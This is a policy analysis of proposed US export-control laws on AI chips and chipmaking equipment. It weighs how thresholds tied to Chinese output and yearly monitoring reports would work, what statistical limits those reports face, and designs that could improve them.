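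McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the negotiated version is softer, but his remark does not show which kind of list it creates. That depends on whether the final text keeps the enactment date, whether it has a numerical threshold, and which machines it lists regardless of the test.

### A chip limit that moves with Chinese output

The SCALE Act would require the government to track Chinese progress. The Commerce Department would identify the best AI chip that China makes in large enough numbers to meet a quarter of the combined yearly demand of China and the other countries of concern. It would then refuse licenses for any chip more than 10% better. The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) presents this as a way for American companies to compete where China can already supply itself. Chips below that limit would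 still be subject to other controls, such as the Entity List.

The limit depends heavily on an estimate of demand. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. If demand is 2.9 million chips, the 950PR meets 26% of it and sets the limit. If demand is 3.1 million, the 950PR meets 24%, and the draft would require the department to refuse every AI chip license for China, assuming no other Chinese chip qualifies. Nobody can measure Chinese demand accurately enough to distinguish 2.9 million from 3.1 million, especially when buyers would order more if they were free to choose Nvidia.

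The draft excludes chips designed by Chinese companies but made abroad. This is sensible, since Huawei's TSMC dies would otherwise inflate the limit. The draft does not mention foreign memory, so an Ascend chip made by SMIC with stockpiled Korean memory would presumably count as Chinese.

In normal years the limit could rise but not fall, so an increase caused by an overestimate would remain even after later estimates came down. If the best Chinese chip stayed at a performance of 100 while officials estimated it at 100, 120, 90 and 110 in successive years, the limit would go from 110 to 132 and stay there. The Commerce Department could lower it only by telling Congress in writing that a specific security threat required a lower limit.

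A second rule would matter more at first. The department would presume that it should refuse any sale that would take the AI hardware of China and other countries of concern above 5% of the amount in the United States. According to Epoch AI's figures, Chinese companies already owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, so they must have owned more than 5% of the US amount. An exporter might argue that a sale cannot "cause" the total to exceed a limit it has already passed. If officials rejected that argument, the presumption would apply to almost every application.

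The act would also give companies and governments reasons to influence the measurement. Nvidia could sell better chips if officials thought Huawei was making more. If Beijing wanted those chips, it could encourage Chinese companies to overstate their output, and if it preferred to protect Huawei, it could encourage them to understate it. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differed by a factor of four even before any sales limit depended on them.

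### What a yearly series does well

A first report would be most useful for setting a baseline. Nobody published an official count of how many immersion lithography machines Chinese factories had in October 2022, or how many tools were still in crates, so later evaluators have had to reconstruct both from sales figures. A count made in 2027 could not fill that gap, but evaluators in 2030 could use it to measure changes since 2027.

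Annual reports are also useful for finding legal gaps, because the evidence is mostly public and does not depend on estimates. A table of the controls on each machine, made every year since 2022, would have shown that Chinese factories could still buy ASML's NXT:1980i after the first Dutch rule, and when that changed. It would also have shown that allied engineers could still service machines at SMIC in each of those years.

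A yearly deadline can make officials explain a decision they might otherwise avoid. The June text in the U.S. House names several components that officials must consider for the list, including lasers, optics and electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place. If they leave one off, they have to give their reasons and certify that the government has no information suggesting it belongs there. This is much stronger than a general request for a list, because it would be obvious if officials said nothing about a named component.

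### Why a year is often the wrong period

A Chinese factory might order machines in 2023, install them in 2025 and sell its first chips in 2026. A report for 2026 would show output rising, even if export controls had blocked that type of machine for more than two years. Stockpiling distorts yearly figures in a similar way.

Rules also change too often for a yearly summary to describe them well. A report that covered only the rules as they stood in December 2025 would have missed the months that year when H20 sales to China stopped. BIS is taking comments on the November 2026 remote access rule until mid-January 2027, and the commerce secretary can add to the rule's list of five countries with a high risk of diversion.

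Even an accurate inventory of rules can mislead readers about which rules are enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but removed its text only in November 2026. For those 18 months, a complete list of US chip regulations would have included a licensing system that BIS never enforced.

Evidence of diversion often arrives years late. ABC News reports that on 8 December 2026 a court unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese electronics executive working for Megaspeed conspired to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China. The government had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. A yearly report can account for such delays by revising its earlier figures, as statistical agencies do for economic growth, but none of the three proposals requires this.

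Much of the remaining evidence is secret. The agencies that hold it, BIS and the State Department, would certify the results of their own rules and diplomacy under the MATCH Act. The House text adds the Defense and Energy Departments as a check, but GAO found that these departments cannot easily see all of BIS's license information, so they could end up helping to approve a report without having examined its evidence.

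### How large a change has to be before it shows

Suppose a yearly report estimates that China made 100,000 advanced chips, with a margin of error of 50%. The true figure is then probably between 50,000 and 150,000. The next year's estimate has the same percentage margin.

The simplest test is to wait until the two ranges no longer overlap. The second estimate would have to exceed 300,000, because the bottom of its range is half the estimate and the top of the first range is 150,000. If production doubled, the ranges would still overlap widely.

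That test is stricter than necessary, because two independent errors are unlikely to be as large as possible in opposite directions. If the margins are 95% ranges, statisticians combine them by adding their squares. In thousands of chips, a second estimate E shows a real change when:

(E − 100)² > 50² + (E ÷ 2)²

This holds when E is above about 221 or below about 45, so the estimate must rise by about 121% or fall by about 55%. A true change of exactly that size would still pass the test only about half the time, since the estimates can be too high or too low. For an 80% chance of detecting growth, true production would have to roughly triple.

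Using the same method every year makes comparisons between years much more reliable. Analysts who overestimate SMIC's yield in one year will probably do so again in the next, and an error that repeats in the same proportion does not affect the growth rate. Suppose repeated errors contribute a margin of 40% to each year's estimate and new errors contribute 30%. The combined margin for each year is still about 50% (40² + 30² = 50²), but only the 30% from new errors affects the comparison.

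| Test | Smallest rise that shows | Smallest fall that shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges do not overlap | 200% | 67% |
| Combined margin, new errors every year | 121% | 55% |
| Combined margin, most of the error repeats | 55% | 36% |

If production grew by 30% a year, the first yearly comparison would normally not detect the increase under any of these tests. Growth from the baseline would pass 55% after two years and 121% after four. The June House text expires after five years, allowing five yearly reports, which would be just enough for a steady trend to appear if officials did not change their methods during that time.

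Some real estimates are rougher than this. Epoch AI's central estimate of diverted computing power tripled from 2024 to 2025, but its ranges for the two years overlap. Congress could not reliably tell from a yearly report with ranges that wide whether better enforcement had cut smuggling by a third.

Large, sudden effects of controls are easier to detect. Chinese orders for two of ASML's models fell to zero after the Dutch rule, a change that is clear without a statistical test. Yearly monitoring is therefore most reliable for sales of a few expensive machines, where companies know the exact number, and least reliable for chip output and smuggling. Neither kind of figure is enough on its own to separate the effect of a control from other changes that year.

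### What happened to earlier plans and reports

No one appears to have kept a systematic record of how often required reports on export controls arrive late, stay classified or go unread. A few cases suggest that late publication is not the main problem.

BIS's 2016 workforce plan was supposed to guide its budgets from fiscal 2018 to 2022, but the plan did not appear in its budget requests after fiscal 2017. BIS officials could not tell GAO whether anyone had used it in those years, because the employees responsible had left. The plan was internal, but a yearly report to Congress could also be forgotten if no decision depended on it.

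GAO's study of the chip controls was only a day late, but it did not cover the senators' main question. GAO promised a report on enforcement and foreign partners. If it finished that report and kept it restricted, some members of Congress may have learned from it, but outsiders cannot use it to check what officials say about allies.

A report's recipient may matter as much as its author. The MATCH Act would require reports to the committees that write export control law. H.R. 5287 would require findings to go to the Armed Services Committees, which have less say over BIS. The SCALE Act would go further and tie its assessment to a decision on what companies may sell. That would make the report harder for officials to ignore, but it would also give them more reason to adjust its numbers to get the decision they wanted.

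### Designs that would do better

Evaluators could improve monitoring by setting the indicators before the results come in. For equipment, these could include the number of working immersion machines in advanced factories, Chinese output of high-bandwidth memory, and Chinese toolmakers' share of sales for controlled tools and for uncontrolled ones, which would serve as a comparison group. The draft in the U.S. House of Representatives would partly do this for chips by barring the Commerce Department from changing its indicators until two years after the first assessment. After that, the department would have to give Congress 90 days' notice and its reasons for any change.

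Fixed measures go out of date, as the 2022 limit on link speed did once Nvidia designed chips around it. The size of printed features could also become an outdated measure if Huawei's stacked transistors work. Reporting an old measure beside its replacement for two or three years would keep the series usable. The draft also lets a single congressional committee block a change of measure. A court might strike down that provision, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without passing a law.

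Independent review would address the problem of agencies judging themselves. GAO or an inspector general could check a random sample of licenses each year to see whether the machines arrived where the exporter said they would. The inspector general's audit of BIS's end-use checks shows that outsiders with access to the files can find failures that managers missed. Reviewers are good at checking procedures but have less experience estimating what China would have done without the controls. They would also need access to intelligence and to allied governments' files, which BIS could not grant alone. The courts are unlikely to make up for these limits, because the U.S. House text applies an existing provision that shields export control decisions from most judicial review.

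Officials could also publish a range with every estimate. Jeffrey Kessler's 2025 figure for Huawei's capacity had none, so readers could not tell how unsure BIS was. Critics can object that wide ranges let each side quote the end it prefers, and that China may learn from an unusually narrow range which factory American intelligence has penetrated. Checking the ranges against later evidence would partly address the first objection. If a report publishes ten 90% ranges, about nine should contain the figures that later evidence supports, so after a few years readers could see whether officials had been too confident. The risk of exposing intelligence sources is a good reason to round some estimates or keep them classified, but not to withhold all of them.

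Sharing data with allies would help most with chipmaking equipment, because so few companies sell it. ASML sold 279 deep ultraviolet machines worldwide in 2025, according to ABC News. ASML knows where it delivered each one, and the Dutch government knows which needed a license. If the Netherlands and Japan shared license decisions, deliveries and major repairs, the United States could replace some of its roughest estimates with actual counts.

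Allies have reasons to refuse to share data. The Dutch government would be giving Washington evidence it might use to declare Dutch controls inadequate, at a time when the Dutch government's first priority is to get the MATCH Act removed from the defense bill. Ten Dutch lawmakers have asked their government to press the European Commission to reject the act's reach beyond US borders, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). An agreement to share data would be easier to reach if it did not trigger American controls automatically, but then Congress would have less power to act on what it learned.

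Companies would also worry that published figures could reveal their sales to competitors. Even if governments published only the total number of immersion machines delivered to China, ASML could subtract its own deliveries to learn how many Nikon had sold, because they are the only major suppliers. Waiting a year or two to publish would make the figure less useful to ASML, but it would also give Congress older evidence.
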